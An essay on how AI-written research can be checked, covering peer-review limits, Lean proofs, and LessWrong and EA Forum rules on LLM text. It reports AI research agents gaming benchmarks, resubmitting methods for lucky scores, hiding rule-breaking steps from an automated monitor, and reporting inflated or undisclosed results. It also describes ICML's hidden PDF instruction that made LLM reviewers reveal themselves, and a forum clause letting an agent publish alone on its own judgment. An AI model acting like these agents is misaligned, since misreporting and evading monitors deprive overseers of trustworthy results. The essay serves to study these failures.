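A company that publishes AI-written safety research may say that a person reviewed it, but that person could have read the text once or spent a month repeating the experiment. Different checks would find different errors in the flattery study, where a chatbot abandoned 15% of its correct answers when users disagreed.

| Check | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
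|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | A rate of 15% in the abstract and 12% in the results | A mistake in the code that produced the 15% |
| Checking the references | A hallucinated reference, or a real paper that does not support the claim | Earlier work that the paper should have cited |
| Comparing the code with its description | Code that counts "You could be right" as giving in when the paper says it does not | A failed run that the agent never mentioned |
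| Rerunning the experiment | A figure that came from luck, or that the agent made up | A bug that produces the same wrong figure again |
| Judging whether the conclusion follows | A verdict on all flattery drawn from questions about facts | A fault in evidence that the reviewer takes on trust |

No single check would have exposed all the cheating in Anthropic's August experiment. Anthropic sorts most of it into three kinds. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would raise its score. A rerun would probably bring that score back down. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark. A rerun would reproduce their high scores, so a reviewer would have to look at the data. Agents also hid rule-breaking steps from the automated review that approved each method. A reviewer could find those steps by comparing the code with its description.

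Ordinary peer review often checks much less than this. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reviewers had to read the full body of a paper but not necessarily the appendices and supplementary material, where authors usually put their code. Reviewers also miss errors in what they do read. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had planted.

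### What a paper leaves out

A reviewer who sees only the finished paper may be unable to find some faults. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested this with Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning projects and write the papers. They invented a task, sorting rows of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, that could not have been in either system's training data. They looked for four faults: choosing convenient benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, choosing flattering measures of success, and reporting only the luckiest results.

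When Agent Laboratory had to pick four of 20 datasets, it took the first four on the list 82% of the time, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets if it could see the best existing score on each one. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system deliberately chose flattering measures.

In the test for data leakage, 20% or 30% of the test answers were deliberately wrong, so an honest method should score at most about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported a perfect score in three of its 20 runs, although it had not looked at the test answers. In several runs it had used only part of the data, or data it had made up, and its papers did not always disclose this.

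Luo and colleagues also gave the systems five versions of a project and recorded which one each system chose to report. When the version that did worst in training and validation also did worst on the final test, the AI Scientist v2 never chose it. When the researchers swapped the test scores so that this version had the best one, the system chose it 49% of the time. The system was using the final test to decide what to report, which makes the reported score too high.

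To test how well a reviewer could detect these faults, they had an LLM, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, examine 200 projects for each fault, half of them faulty. Given only the paper, it was right 51.4% of the time, which is about chance. When it also had the code and the logs (the step-by-step record of what the system did), it was right 74.0% of the time. The share of faulty projects it caught rose from 47% to 78%, and the share of sound projects it wrongly flagged fell from 44% to 30%.

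Those false accusations would matter more in practice, where fewer projects might be faulty. If one project in ten had a given fault, the reviewer with full records would flag 78 faulty projects and 270 sound ones out of 1,000, so only 22% of its warnings would be correct. For a reviewer with only the paper, about 11% would be correct, hardly better than the 10% expected from picking projects at random.

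The experiment did not measure how well people review, and both the systems and the reviewer are old by the standards of late 2026. Luo and colleagues inserted some of the faults themselves and altered the logs to match, so the logs were accurate. An agent that falsified its logs would be harder to catch. Still, even an expert reviewer cannot find 149 failed attempts in a paper that omits them. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code of AI-run research. Anthropic's monitor worked from such records in the August experiment.

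### The time it takes to read everything

That monitor went through 1,601 records. If a person needed four hours for each, which is only an assumption, the total would be

1,601 × 4 = 6,404 hours

or about three and a half years of full-time work. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its human researchers, the reading would cost about $960,000. The agents produced the work much faster. Five of them spent up to 48 hours on each of ten failures, which comes to at most 2,400 agent-hours.

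Conferences face the same problem on a larger scale. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports 19,814 submissions and roughly 80,000 reviews at another leading conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in one day. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call this "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They argue that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only after people have read it, criticised it and built on it, and that a flood of papers uses up the attention this requires. Their language is harsh, and an unread paper can still be correct. But a safety team deciding whether to release a model cannot wait for a community to review the backlog.

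### Sampling, rerunning and summarising

Reviewers could save time by reading a random sample. Reading 100 of the 1,601 records would take 400 hours. Anthropic confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601, so the sample would have about a 92% chance of including at least one case. It would also give a rough idea of how common cheating was, but it would be a poor way to find any particular case. One of the 39 had reached the top three of its leaderboard, and a sample of 100 would have only a 6% chance of including it.

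Reviewers should therefore also check every result that people plan to use. Reading the top three methods for each of the ten failures would take 120 hours. The random sample is still useful, because it can reveal a problem common to all the work, such as a scoring program that gives credit for the wrong thing.

Rerunning experiments can take less effort than reading through them. Training usually took about 30 minutes on one GPU in the August experiment, so repeating all 1,601 attempts would take roughly 800 GPU-hours, or one working day on 100 GPUs. Repeating them would remove much of the luck from the winning scores. In the earlier example of 150 equally good methods, the winner would probably score close to its true 50% when rerun on fresh questions, instead of 63%.

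Running the same code again repeats its bugs. Replication is stronger when someone else writes new code from the paper's description and, ideally, tests the same claim in a different way. This takes much longer, and outsiders cannot do it at all when the work depends on a company's private model.

Short summaries save the most time but leave out the most evidence. A paper is already a summary of a project, and Luo's reviewer did no better than chance when given only the paper. A summary of a thousand papers is even further removed from the logs. Peer review already relies heavily on AI for summaries. At ICML, area chairs supervise the reviewers and summarise their verdicts. In a survey by Kim and colleagues after the reviewing ended, 46% of the area chairs who described using LLMs had used them to synthesise the reviews. If each claim in a summary linked to the underlying records, people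 could at least check a sample of the claims.

### AI reviewers at the 2026 conferences

AI can also do some of the reviewing. At AAAI 2026, a large general AI conference, every main-track paper received one clearly labelled AI review, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026). ICLR required reviewers who used an LLM to disclose it and held them responsible for its output. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that Pangram, an AI-text detector, classed over 21% of the 75,000 ICLR reviews as LLM-generated.

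In 2025, ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs. For 2026, it tried two rules side by side. The conservative rule banned LLMs completely. The permissive rule let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work or to polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Under both rules, reviewers were fully responsible for what they submitted. ICML's *LLM Policy* lists among its aims keeping human assessment a crucial part of reviewing and respecting authors who do not want their papers fed to LLMs. For 29% of main-track papers, the authors insisted on the conservative rule.

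Kim and colleagues built a randomised experiment into this arrangement. Of the reviewers who would accept either rule, they assigned 1,008 to the conservative one and 912 to the permissive one, then compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers. The average scores differed by 0.002 on a six-point scale. Among papers whose authors allowed LLMs, they also moved a random tenth to the conservative rule. ICML accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the rest.

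In the second comparison, reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Half of that advantage disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. Length can mislead people who judge reviews. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, evaluators rated reviews higher when researchers had padded them without adding useful information.

Many reviewers broke the experiment's two rules, so comparing the rules is not the same as comparing reviews written with and without AI. In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative rule admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule admitted at least one forbidden use. Many blamed their workload or said they did not know what was allowed. Under the permissive rule, 41% of reviewers reported using an LLM to check whether a paper was technically correct, a potentially valuable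 use that the rules did not mention.

ICML caught far fewer people breaking its rules on LLM use than later admitted it. The organisers hid an instruction in each PDF telling any LLM that read it to include two particular phrases in the review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a false match was very unlikely. This caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. ICML rejected the 497 papers submitted by the 398 of them who were reviewing in return for submitting their own work. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the trick is easy to get around and may catch only careless reviewers who copy an LLM's output directly. Many survey respondents thought no rule on LLM use could be enforced, and proposed holding reviewers accountable for the quality of the reviews they sign.

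These figures don't measure whether AI makes reviews more accurate, since area chairs rated the reviews without checking them against known errors. But in the experiments that Kim and colleagues cite, GPT-4, a 2023 model, could identify certain planted flaws. AI reviewers also noticed many of the problems in the NeurIPS-style papers that Kirgis and colleagues had agents write. It is therefore worth having an AI read the logs and code as an extra check, though it may miss some of the same problems as the agent that did the work.

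### Accepting the machine's answer

A person who checks an AI's work, or who uses an AI to check it, has to be willing to overrule the AI. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, makes people less likely to do so. Kim and colleagues cite studies from other fields in which AI assistance biased people's judgement or encouraged them to rely on it too much. They also cite work in which it improved people's judgement, so the effect depends on the setting.

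The evidence from peer review is much more limited. Of the ICML reviewers who used LLMs, 84% said they had read and verified the output very or extremely carefully. But these are self-reports, and people who trust a machine too much may not realize they do. About 17% did not say that they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews. One respondent wrote that they may sometimes have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

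The nearly identical scores in the randomised experiment suggest that permission to use LLMs did not make reviewers more lenient or harsher overall. They do not rule out automation bias, because an LLM could lead one reviewer to overlook a real flaw and another to object to an imaginary one without changing the average score.

A more direct test would be to plant errors in AI-written reviews and count how many the human reviewers correct. Reviewers could also record their verdicts before seeing the AI's, which would make it easier to tell when the AI's verdict had changed their minds and whether the change was correct.

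### What a computer-checked proof settles

In mathematics, people can leave checking a proof's steps entirely to a computer. A person or an AI writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program verifies every step. This works very well. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its theorems, none of which came from the three papers since retracted over a sign error.

People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Someone writing this in Lean might forget the word "positive". Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the resulting statement is false. Lean would never accept a proof of it, but a different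 mistake could produce a true statement that is much easier to prove than the intended one.

For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems, the Lean code does not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. A reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code might assume that the computer had checked all of it.

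People can have a lot to check, though far less than the whole proof. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that a person would have to check. According to Xena, nobody is yet known to have checked all these definitions carefully.

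A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof beside it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An AI that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it may replace a faulty step with a different argument. The theorem is then proved, but the written proof could still contain the error.

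OpenAI sent a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a mathematical object. The theory underlies the modern account of the strong nuclear force. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. The committee's job was to find out whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the definitions in the code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal one.

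The committee found that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. It wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Checking the proof in Lean could not have revealed the weakness, because the proof of the weaker theorem was valid.

Safety researchers would find it harder to review a theorem that some AI system is honest. Physicists already had a standard account of Yang–Mills theory to compare with the code. Reviewers of the honesty theorem would first have to agree on a formal definition of honesty, and then on whether the system in the proof was a good enough model of the real one.

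The committee also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work the construction builds on. A proof checker cannot detect this, and neither can a reviewer who only confirms that every listed reference is real. The reviewer has to know the field well enough to notice what is missing.

Some people had criticised the committee for withholding the proof while its members worked. On November 25, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the experience had persuaded them that a short, fixed period of checking before release was valuable, but that the physics community should decide the policy in an open discussion. They would not delay any releases until then. That day they released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked each item as unassessed, and noted the problems they already knew about.

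## Why forums restrict LLM text, and how their rules work

Much AI safety research first appears on LessWrong or on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement about how to do the most good. Neither site uses peer reviewers. Moderators screen new users' first posts, and readers then vote posts up or down, which gives each author a score called karma. Readers of a post about a new test for scheming seldom have time to read its code or rerun its experiments, so they have to trust the author to some extent. Both forums have adopted rules on LLM text, largely because many users are unsure how far to trust an author who may not have written the words.

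### Text as testimony

The fullest argument for caring who wrote a text is *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), a LessWrong essay by a user called TsviBT. It starts from a natural objection. If two people think in different ways but publish identical texts, readers get the same words from both, so the thinking behind the words seems not to matter. TsviBT replies that it does matter, because how readers should interpret a text, and how they should deal with the person who published it, depend on how it came about. The argument has four steps:

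1. When people share words, they care about the mental states that produced the words, often more than about the words themselves.
2. As of 2025, LLM text does not have those mental states behind it.
3. LLM text therefore cannot do the job in communication that a person's text does.
4. So people should not share LLM text as if someone had written it, and readers should not read it that way.

Much of the essay is about what readers get when a person asserts a claim. The person implies that the claim is relevant, that they believe it, and that they reached it in a way that usually leads to true beliefs. They also stake some of their reputation on it, because readers remember who was right about what. Readers can also ask them questions. Suppose the write-up of the flattery study includes the claim that the chatbot gives in because its training rewarded agreement. A reader could ask the author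 which other explanations they considered. If an LLM wrote that sentence, the author may not have considered any.

Readers also need to trace testimony to its origin. TsviBT imagines David deciding that a community should ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, David has only one witness. A company makes the same mistake if it counts ten safety papers as independent when they share an assumption. LLM text makes this mistake more likely because it repeats what people generally say about a subject without showing where any of it came from.

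The second step drew the most criticism. Commenters pointed out that GPT-5 could already write code, look things up and correct itself during a task, which looks a lot like investigating. TsviBT answered that LLMs lacked the deeper kind of investigation that produces new concepts. This claim is harder to defend now that AI systems have proved major theorems, but the conclusion does not depend on it. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* adds that even if LLMs were genuine minds, their text would still not be the testimony of the person who posts it. One commenter made the same point about human ghostwriters, who had never caused much trouble because they cost so much more than an LLM.

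Authorship also matters less when readers can check the content themselves. Another commenter compared two imaginary posts. One gives a 2,000-digit counterexample to a famous conjecture about whole numbers, and anyone can easily verify that it works. The other collects Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. If an LLM had produced both, the first would keep its value and the second would be worthless.

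Most writing on AI safety falls between these extremes. One example is a post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who used Claude Opus 4.1 to produce the text and then edited it substantially. The post said that spending time online unsupervised as a teenager had been "basically great" for him. The commenter cited this as a sentence that would lose its value if Claude had made it up, then found it word for word in the draft Shlegeris had written before using Claude.

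### Effort, vouching and altered meaning

Justis Mills, an editor who gives feedback on LessWrong drafts, explains in *Don't Let LLMs Write For You* (2026) why readers could once take clear prose as evidence of thought. When people write about something they do not understand, their prose is a mess until they sort out the idea. An LLM will turn even a vague idea into clear prose. If the author asks it for citations and no good ones exist, it finds poor ones and cites them with authority. If the author asks it for holes in a muddled argument, it makes some up, and the author adds caveats to address them. The finished post has sources and caveats but no considered thought behind them.

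Authors who let an LLM write for them also miss what they would have noticed while writing. Mills once asked Claude to revise the abstract of an academic paper to satisfy its reviewers, and the result looked good. Mills noticed only after rewriting the abstract from scratch that Claude had included unnecessary material and emphasised unimportant points.

Grunewald (2026), in *Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything Substantive*, goes line by line through a paragraph that Claude Fable 5 wrote about AI chip smuggling, a subject he has researched. The paragraph implies that chips are easy to smuggle because they are compact, but smugglers usually move whole servers, which are not compact, and relabel them instead of hiding them. It also gives a range of estimates whose lower end he thinks is almost certainly wrong, though he says his own 2023 report, which underestimated the problem,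 may have been in Claude's training data. Someone who knew less about smuggling would probably have missed these faults when reading the paragraph, but would have noticed where they were confused if they had tried to write it themselves.

A paragraph generated from a one-line prompt is weak evidence about text an LLM writes from an author's detailed notes, although Grunewald finds similar errors when Claude summarises his meetings from full transcripts. Everyday reading can also mislead people about LLM prose. As a commenter told Mills, readers who dislike it recognise the bad examples and mistake the good ones for human writing, so nothing they read changes their minds. Mills accepted that skilled users might exist but kept the advice simple, as one might tell people not to go cave diving and expect the few experts to ignore it. *In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (Stafiniak, 2026), a reply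 that lists Claude as co-author, grants that the failures Mills describes are real but argues that one form of the practice is worth defending.

Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, worries less about false statements than about what authors vouch for. By publishing a post, an author implicitly vouches that each sentence is interesting and a worthwhile part of a larger conversation. An LLM can add sentences that are true and that the author agrees with, but that nobody needs to read. If 1,000 people read 500 such words at 250 words a minute, they waste about 33 hours in total.

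LLM editing can also change what a text means without the author noticing. LessWrong gave this as a reason for its current policy. LLMs rephrase sentences, add qualifiers and swap words, and authors tend to skim the result. Suppose a draft of the flattery study reads "the chatbot gave up 60 of its 400 correct answers", and an LLM changes this to "the chatbot frequently abandons its beliefs under pressure". The edit adds the claims that 15% is frequent and that the chatbot has beliefs.

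These reasons support different rules. Authors can fix a lack of effort by spending enough time on an LLM's draft. That time solves the testimony problem only if the author can then answer for every sentence. Otherwise, readers need a label showing whose words they are reading. LessWrong's first rule was mostly about effort and quality, and a year later the site replaced it with one based on testimony.

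### LessWrong's rule of March 2025

Before LessWrong had a detailed rule, the writer Gwern suggested a simple one in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*. Authors must improve AI text before posting it, unless they are posting it as a sample of AI text. LessWrong's policy, adopted in March 2025, was similar but more exact. It barred first-time writers from using any AI text, but let established users include it if they added significant value beyond what the AI had produced, met a high standard of quality and vouched for everything in the result.

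As a rough guide, authors were to spend at least one minute per 50 words, or 40 minutes on a post of 2,000 words. The moderators thought this was enough time to read the text several times and edit it heavily. They also required authors to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand, and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant.

Authors could skip the editing if they put the AI text in a labelled section that was collapsed by default and the post made sense without it. Someone could share a long chatbot conversation this way. They could also quote AI text to analyse it, as a researcher might when describing a model's answers to a test.

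The policy had separate terms for AI agents, and those terms remain in force. An agent may write and submit a post only with a human who puts substantial thought and time into it and vouches for the result. The main author must be an existing human account. The one exception is that an agent may post alone if it has information that is not widely known and believes, after thinking it through, that publishing it will substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. This applies even if someone would prefer to keep the information secret. The moderators said the exception was more likely to apply to an agent that was the only copy of itself, was at or beyond the known frontier of capability, and was not publicly known to exist. They asked agents that were unsure to contact them first.

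The rule on style caused the most trouble. Nearly all LLM text at the time had the style of an AI assistant, so in practice the rule banned LLM writing altogether. The moderators said they enforced it mostly consistently on new users but "very inconsistently" on existing ones, which they blamed on how they had set up moderation. Style was also a poor test of whether an author could vouch for a text. A commenter on the 2025 policy pointed out that someone could almost satisfy it by telling the LLM not to write in the standard LLM style. An author who had checked every claim but kept the LLM's phrasing would still have broken the rule.

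### The replacement of March 2026

In March 2026, LessWrong introduced a new policy along with a new text editor. The moderators cited TsviBT's essay as an influence. They took no position on whether LLM text could be testimony of some kind, but held that it was not the testimony of the person who posted it. An author asked by a reader why they are so confident about a claim should not have to reply that they did not write that sentence and, on rereading it, do not really believe it.

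The policy defines "LLM output" to include:

- text that an LLM wrote entirely
- text that a person wrote and an LLM then substantially edited
- text that an LLM wrote and a person then edited

The rule does not cover computer code, or text that a person wrote and an LLM lightly edited. It also does not cover a person's own prose about facts, arguments or examples that they found or developed with an LLM's help, unless they borrow the LLM's language. Some users feared that this condition would apply to anyone who had picked up a useful term from a chatbot. The moderators explained that they meant whole phrases, such as the headings that chatbots often write.

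The policy doesn't define an exact boundary between light and substantial editing. Its only guidance, in a footnote, is that the moderators will know it when they see it. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, later clarified that an LLM may suggest changes to a few scattered sentences, but that the edit is heavy if it rewrites several sentences in a row or adds paragraphs.

LLM output must go in a content block, which is a marked section whose header names the model, or in a folded section that contains only LLM output. A detector checks the text outside the blocks, and the site automatically rejects a post that scores above a threshold. The moderators lowered that threshold and extended automatic rejection to established users, who had mostly escaped it before. New users can include blocks, but moderators are unlikely to approve a first post that consists mostly of them.

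Under the new policy, established authors can now publish as much LLM text as they like if they label it, but they can no longer expect moderators to overlook unlabeled LLM text.

Ruby (2026), in *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, reports that the detector, Pangram, flagged 74% of sampled posts from new users in 2026, up from 16% in 2024. Among established users, the share rose from 3% to 6%. Each sample had 80 posts, so the rise among established users amounts to only two or three posts and could be chance, but the rise among new users is far too large for that. LessWrong relies on the detector especially to screen new users' first submissions. The figures do not measure how many of the flagged posts were bad.

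Readers quickly complained that they could not see the labels. The text in a block differs from the rest mainly in its font, and some readers thought that only the first paragraph under the model's name was LLM text. The designers had made the blocks subtle so that authors would not avoid them and curious readers could find out who wrote a passage. Several readers replied that they wanted to always be aware of who wrote what they were reading.

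### Applying the rule to four drafts

As an example of how the rule works, suppose the flattery study's author wants to publish the results on LessWrong and could produce the text in any of four ways.

The author might dictate the post and have an LLM clean up the transcript. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asked about this because he often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. Habryka replied that he had not thought of dictation when considering the policy and that it was a completely different case. A dictated post needs no block if the editing after transcription is light, and the LLM may also suggest moving sections around. But "cleaning up" can mean anything from deleting hesitations to supplying missing steps in an argument, and if the LLM adds an explanation of why the chatbot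 flatters, that explanation is the LLM's rather than the author's.

If an author writes a full draft and asks an LLM to rewrite it, the result belongs in a block, even if every idea is the author's. The author can avoid this by asking for suggestions and making the changes by hand. A moderator said that people who skip this step in serious writing are arguably making a mistake. LessWrong's editor lets an LLM comment on a draft for this purpose.

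The definition counts an LLM's draft as LLM output however much a person edits it. Read literally, it covers a post whose author has replaced nine sentences out of ten. This is stricter than the reasoning behind it, since TsviBT accepts that the objection to LLM text weakens as a person changes more of it. The moderators are more flexible in practice, and authors who have heavily edited an LLM's draft and stand behind all of it can message them before publishing to ask permission to leave out the block.

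In the last case, an agent designs the flattery study, writes the scoring code, asks the 500 questions and interprets the answers, and the author then describes the study in their own words. The text doesn't need a block, because the rule concerns who wrote the sentences, not who produced the evidence. The errors and misreporting described in earlier sections could therefore reach readers in text written entirely by a human.

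Some users thought this was backwards. One cared far more about whether an LLM had supplied the facts than about whether it had written the words, and suggested that authors flag any LLM-supplied fact they had not verified. Another replied that relying on unverified facts from an LLM was ordinary bad research, no different from relying on a poor website. A third cited a LessWrong post on solar storms that the site had promoted to its readers. An expert had reportedly said that the post's plasma physics was mostly wrong. The moderator who had defended the post conceded that it probably contained more errors than he would have wanted, but still thought that most complaints about its author's use of LLMs for research missed the point.

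### Objections from careful writers

Nanda's main objection was that the policy puts many kinds of LLM assistance, with very different amounts of human work, under one label that readers will take to mean "LLM slop which you should ignore". As he read the policy, he would have had to label several of his own popular posts. He said he would have broken the rule or published them on a personal blog instead. He proposed a tag with a range of options for how much an LLM had contributed.

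A moderator replied that such a tag would achieve almost none of the policy's aims. LessWrong authors often report their own experience, with phrases such as "I was surprised by this result". If an LLM invented the surprise, telling readers that it wrote half the post does not help them work out which reports are real.

Nanda then suggested that authors could declare that they stood by a text as much as if they had written it. The moderators agreed that this was roughly the right standard but did not trust people to judge whether they met it. They said that even users with high karma had been misjudging this, though less often than new users.

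The moderators also told Nanda that the posts he had listed were fine. None of them set off the detector, and he had said that he removed anything an LLM added that would be false testimony. This settled his case but made the policy harder to interpret. If posts with substantial LLM assistance need no label because they read like human writing, the moderators are in effect judging style again, which is what went wrong with the 2025 rule. In a discussion of *a letter to the editor*, a new member's post about the many rejections on the site, one user said that nobody really minded skilful use of AI and that the policy was about quality. Another had understood the change to mean that moderators would stop judging AI use by the quality of the result.

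Other writers said that they and the LLM revised each other's sentences so often that no passage clearly belonged to either. The moderators agreed that the blocks did not fit such work well. For now, authors can label a block as co-written by a person and an LLM. The moderators have considered letting authors show the prompt and how much they edited the reply.

People who need help with English have more to lose from these restrictions. A scientist who commented on *Don't Let LLMs Write For You* pointed out that most authors of scientific papers are not native speakers. Journals reject broken English, and before LLMs these authors often had to beg a colleague to correct their work for free. A LessWrong user who relied on Claude to turn their thoughts into "normal speak" reported that, in one discussion, a comment written with Claude's help got 13 upvotes and one they wrote alone got 1.

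LessWrong's policy exempts light editing, such as correcting grammar, but not translation or rewriting a whole post. Grunewald thinks it can be acceptable to have an AI translate something the author wrote in their own language, preferably with a note saying so, because AI preserves meaning better when translating than when drafting from notes. The argument from testimony has little force against translation, since the claims are the author's. Altered meaning is a more serious concern, because an author with weak English is the least able to notice when a translation has made a claim stronger.

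### Whether the rule buries good automated research

Shortly before the new policy took effect, a user argued with a moderator that it would discourage the work the field might soon need most. Someone who used agents to do alignment research would have to produce good research and then persuade people to read it even though it came from an AI. The user thought good research should be enough, because the people best at directing agents may not have established reputations. The user expected few of them to spend weeks guiding an agent if the result would be treated the same as careless chatbot essays.

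The user also thought that the moderators could handle more LLM posts, because the user had counted only about a dozen rejected by hand for LLM writing in six months. But the great majority of rejections were automatic, so that count is weak evidence of how much poor material the site receives.

The moderator replied that people were free to use LLMs for research and write it up themselves. He said a large share of the work behind Ryan Greenblatt's latest experiments on LessWrong had surely come from LLMs, and he expected that share to grow. He urged the user to look through the rejected posts and ask whether publishing them unmarked would improve the site. He doubted that LLMs could produce any automated alignment research yet. He thought it over 80% likely that, once they could, the work would come first from AI companies, which would have no trouble finding readers.

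Anthropic's experiments in April and August 2026 have since shown that he was too doubtful about well-defined problems, though he was right that a company would get there first. He also argued, in a point that has held up better, that unless automated research becomes extremely cheap, the expert time needed to verify and write up a result, or to recommend it to others, will be a small part of its cost.

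In Anthropic's August experiment, each research agent wrote a mini-paper about its method before testing it. On LessWrong, those mini-papers would have to go in blocks, but a human researcher's account of the best ten methods would not. The rule makes it harder to publish an agent's write-up, but not its findings. This is reasonable as long as a person can understand the findings well enough to explain them, since someone who cannot explain them cannot vouch for them. The rule would become an obstacle if agents produced valuable work that nobody could yet explain. It is already an obstacle for newcomers who rely on an agent to write, because they have no reputation to help persuade a moderator to make an exception.

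### The EA Forum's more permissive policy

The EA Forum adopted its own policy on May 7, 2026. In *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, its moderators, Tremlett and Francis (2026), rejected a ban on LLM text because some authors find LLMs very useful for getting their ideas across and some readers do not mind the result. They also rejected leaving everything to the voters, because voters have to read a post before they can judge it, and LLM posts can look worth reading while containing only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. The moderators chose what they called the "liberal" option. Authors had to disclose LLM text at the top of the post, readers could decide whether to continue, and moderators would move more of the poor posts off the front page.

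Tremlett and Francis also recommended some uses, such as asking an LLM for feedback, having it correct a non-native speaker's grammar, or passing a draft back and forth with it until the result was good. They discouraged authors from posting unedited text that an LLM had expanded from their bullet points, or repeating statistics it had found without checking them.

Users disagreed about the disclosure. One complained that it took up the first line of a post, which should tell readers something interesting. Tremlett answered that it was there for readers, who might otherwise get halfway through a post before finding out that it was written with AI. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought that putting the disclosure at the top made LLM use look shameful, and that some authors might write worse posts to avoid having to disclose. Tremlett acknowledged that he had wanted to slightly discourage using AI for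 a final draft, but doubted that many posts would suffer.

Two other users disagreed about why it matters who drafted a text. Brad West thought that disclosure rules should not be based on drafting. Under such a rule, an author who puts an AI's mistaken research into their own words can disclose nothing, while one who revises an LLM's sentences many times until they express a well-checked argument has to warn readers. Nick Laing agreed that either a person or an AI could do bad research, but thought that votes would deal with that. He also wanted to know that he was talking to a person, which he could not learn from votes. He considered the meeting of minds half the purpose of the forum, so his concern would remain even if AI research improved enough to resolve West's.

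The disclosure rule lasted about eight weeks. Authors who had not used AI, or had used it only for research, added unnecessary disclosures. Others posted low-effort LLM text under a notice claiming they had edited it substantially and endorsed it. On July 3, the moderators stopped requiring disclosure and began labelling posts automatically. Pangram scans each post, and the forum marks it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or gives it no label. The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can see their label before publishing and dispute it with the moderators. Comments and short posts called quick takes get no labels, though the moderators would like authors to disclose AI use in them.

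| | LessWrong | EA Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Who labels LLM text | The author | The forum, using a detector |
| What the label covers | A passage | The whole post |
| What happens to a post with a lot of unmarked LLM text | The site rejects it automatically | The forum labels it, and moderators may take it off the front page if it is poor |
| LLM research that a person writes up | Needs no label | Needs no label |

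The EA Forum's approach no longer depends on authors being honest about their drafts or good at judging them. But a label such as "mostly AI-written" can apply to a post checked line by line or to one nobody checked, so readers learn little from it about whether the author can answer for the claims. An author who sees an unwelcome label on a draft can also reword the text until the label disappears, without checking anything. LessWrong's blocks are more precise when authors use them properly, because they show which passages are the author's own.

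Neither forum appears to have replaced its policy since. The EA Forum's latest version is from July, and in December 2026 Ruby still linked to the March policy as the one LessWrong enforces. Ruby had tested Pangram partly because some new users whose posts it flagged insisted they had not used AI.

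## Disclosing the use of AI

LessWrong's labelled blocks show which sentences an LLM wrote. Many journals and conferences instead ask for a disclosure, in which authors can also explain what AI did in the research. A researcher who wrote every word of the flattery study by hand could still use a disclosure to report that an agent wrote the scoring code.

A full disclosure would list the tool, the task, how much of the task the tool did, which checks people made, and who is responsible for the result. "An agent wrote the scoring code, and one of us read all of it and scored 100 replies by hand" is much more useful than "We used ChatGPT", because a reviewer can tell which parts a person has checked.

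Editors can use this information to find a reviewer who can read the code, and reviewers can spend their few hours on whatever nobody has checked. Anyone repeating the study needs to know which model wrote the code. If the 15% turns out to be wrong, the university needs to know who was responsible for it. Even co-authors may benefit. In an experiment in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people revised AI-written abstracts. Reviewers accepted 77.3% of the abstracts whose revisers knew about the AI and 70.6% of the others, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.081).

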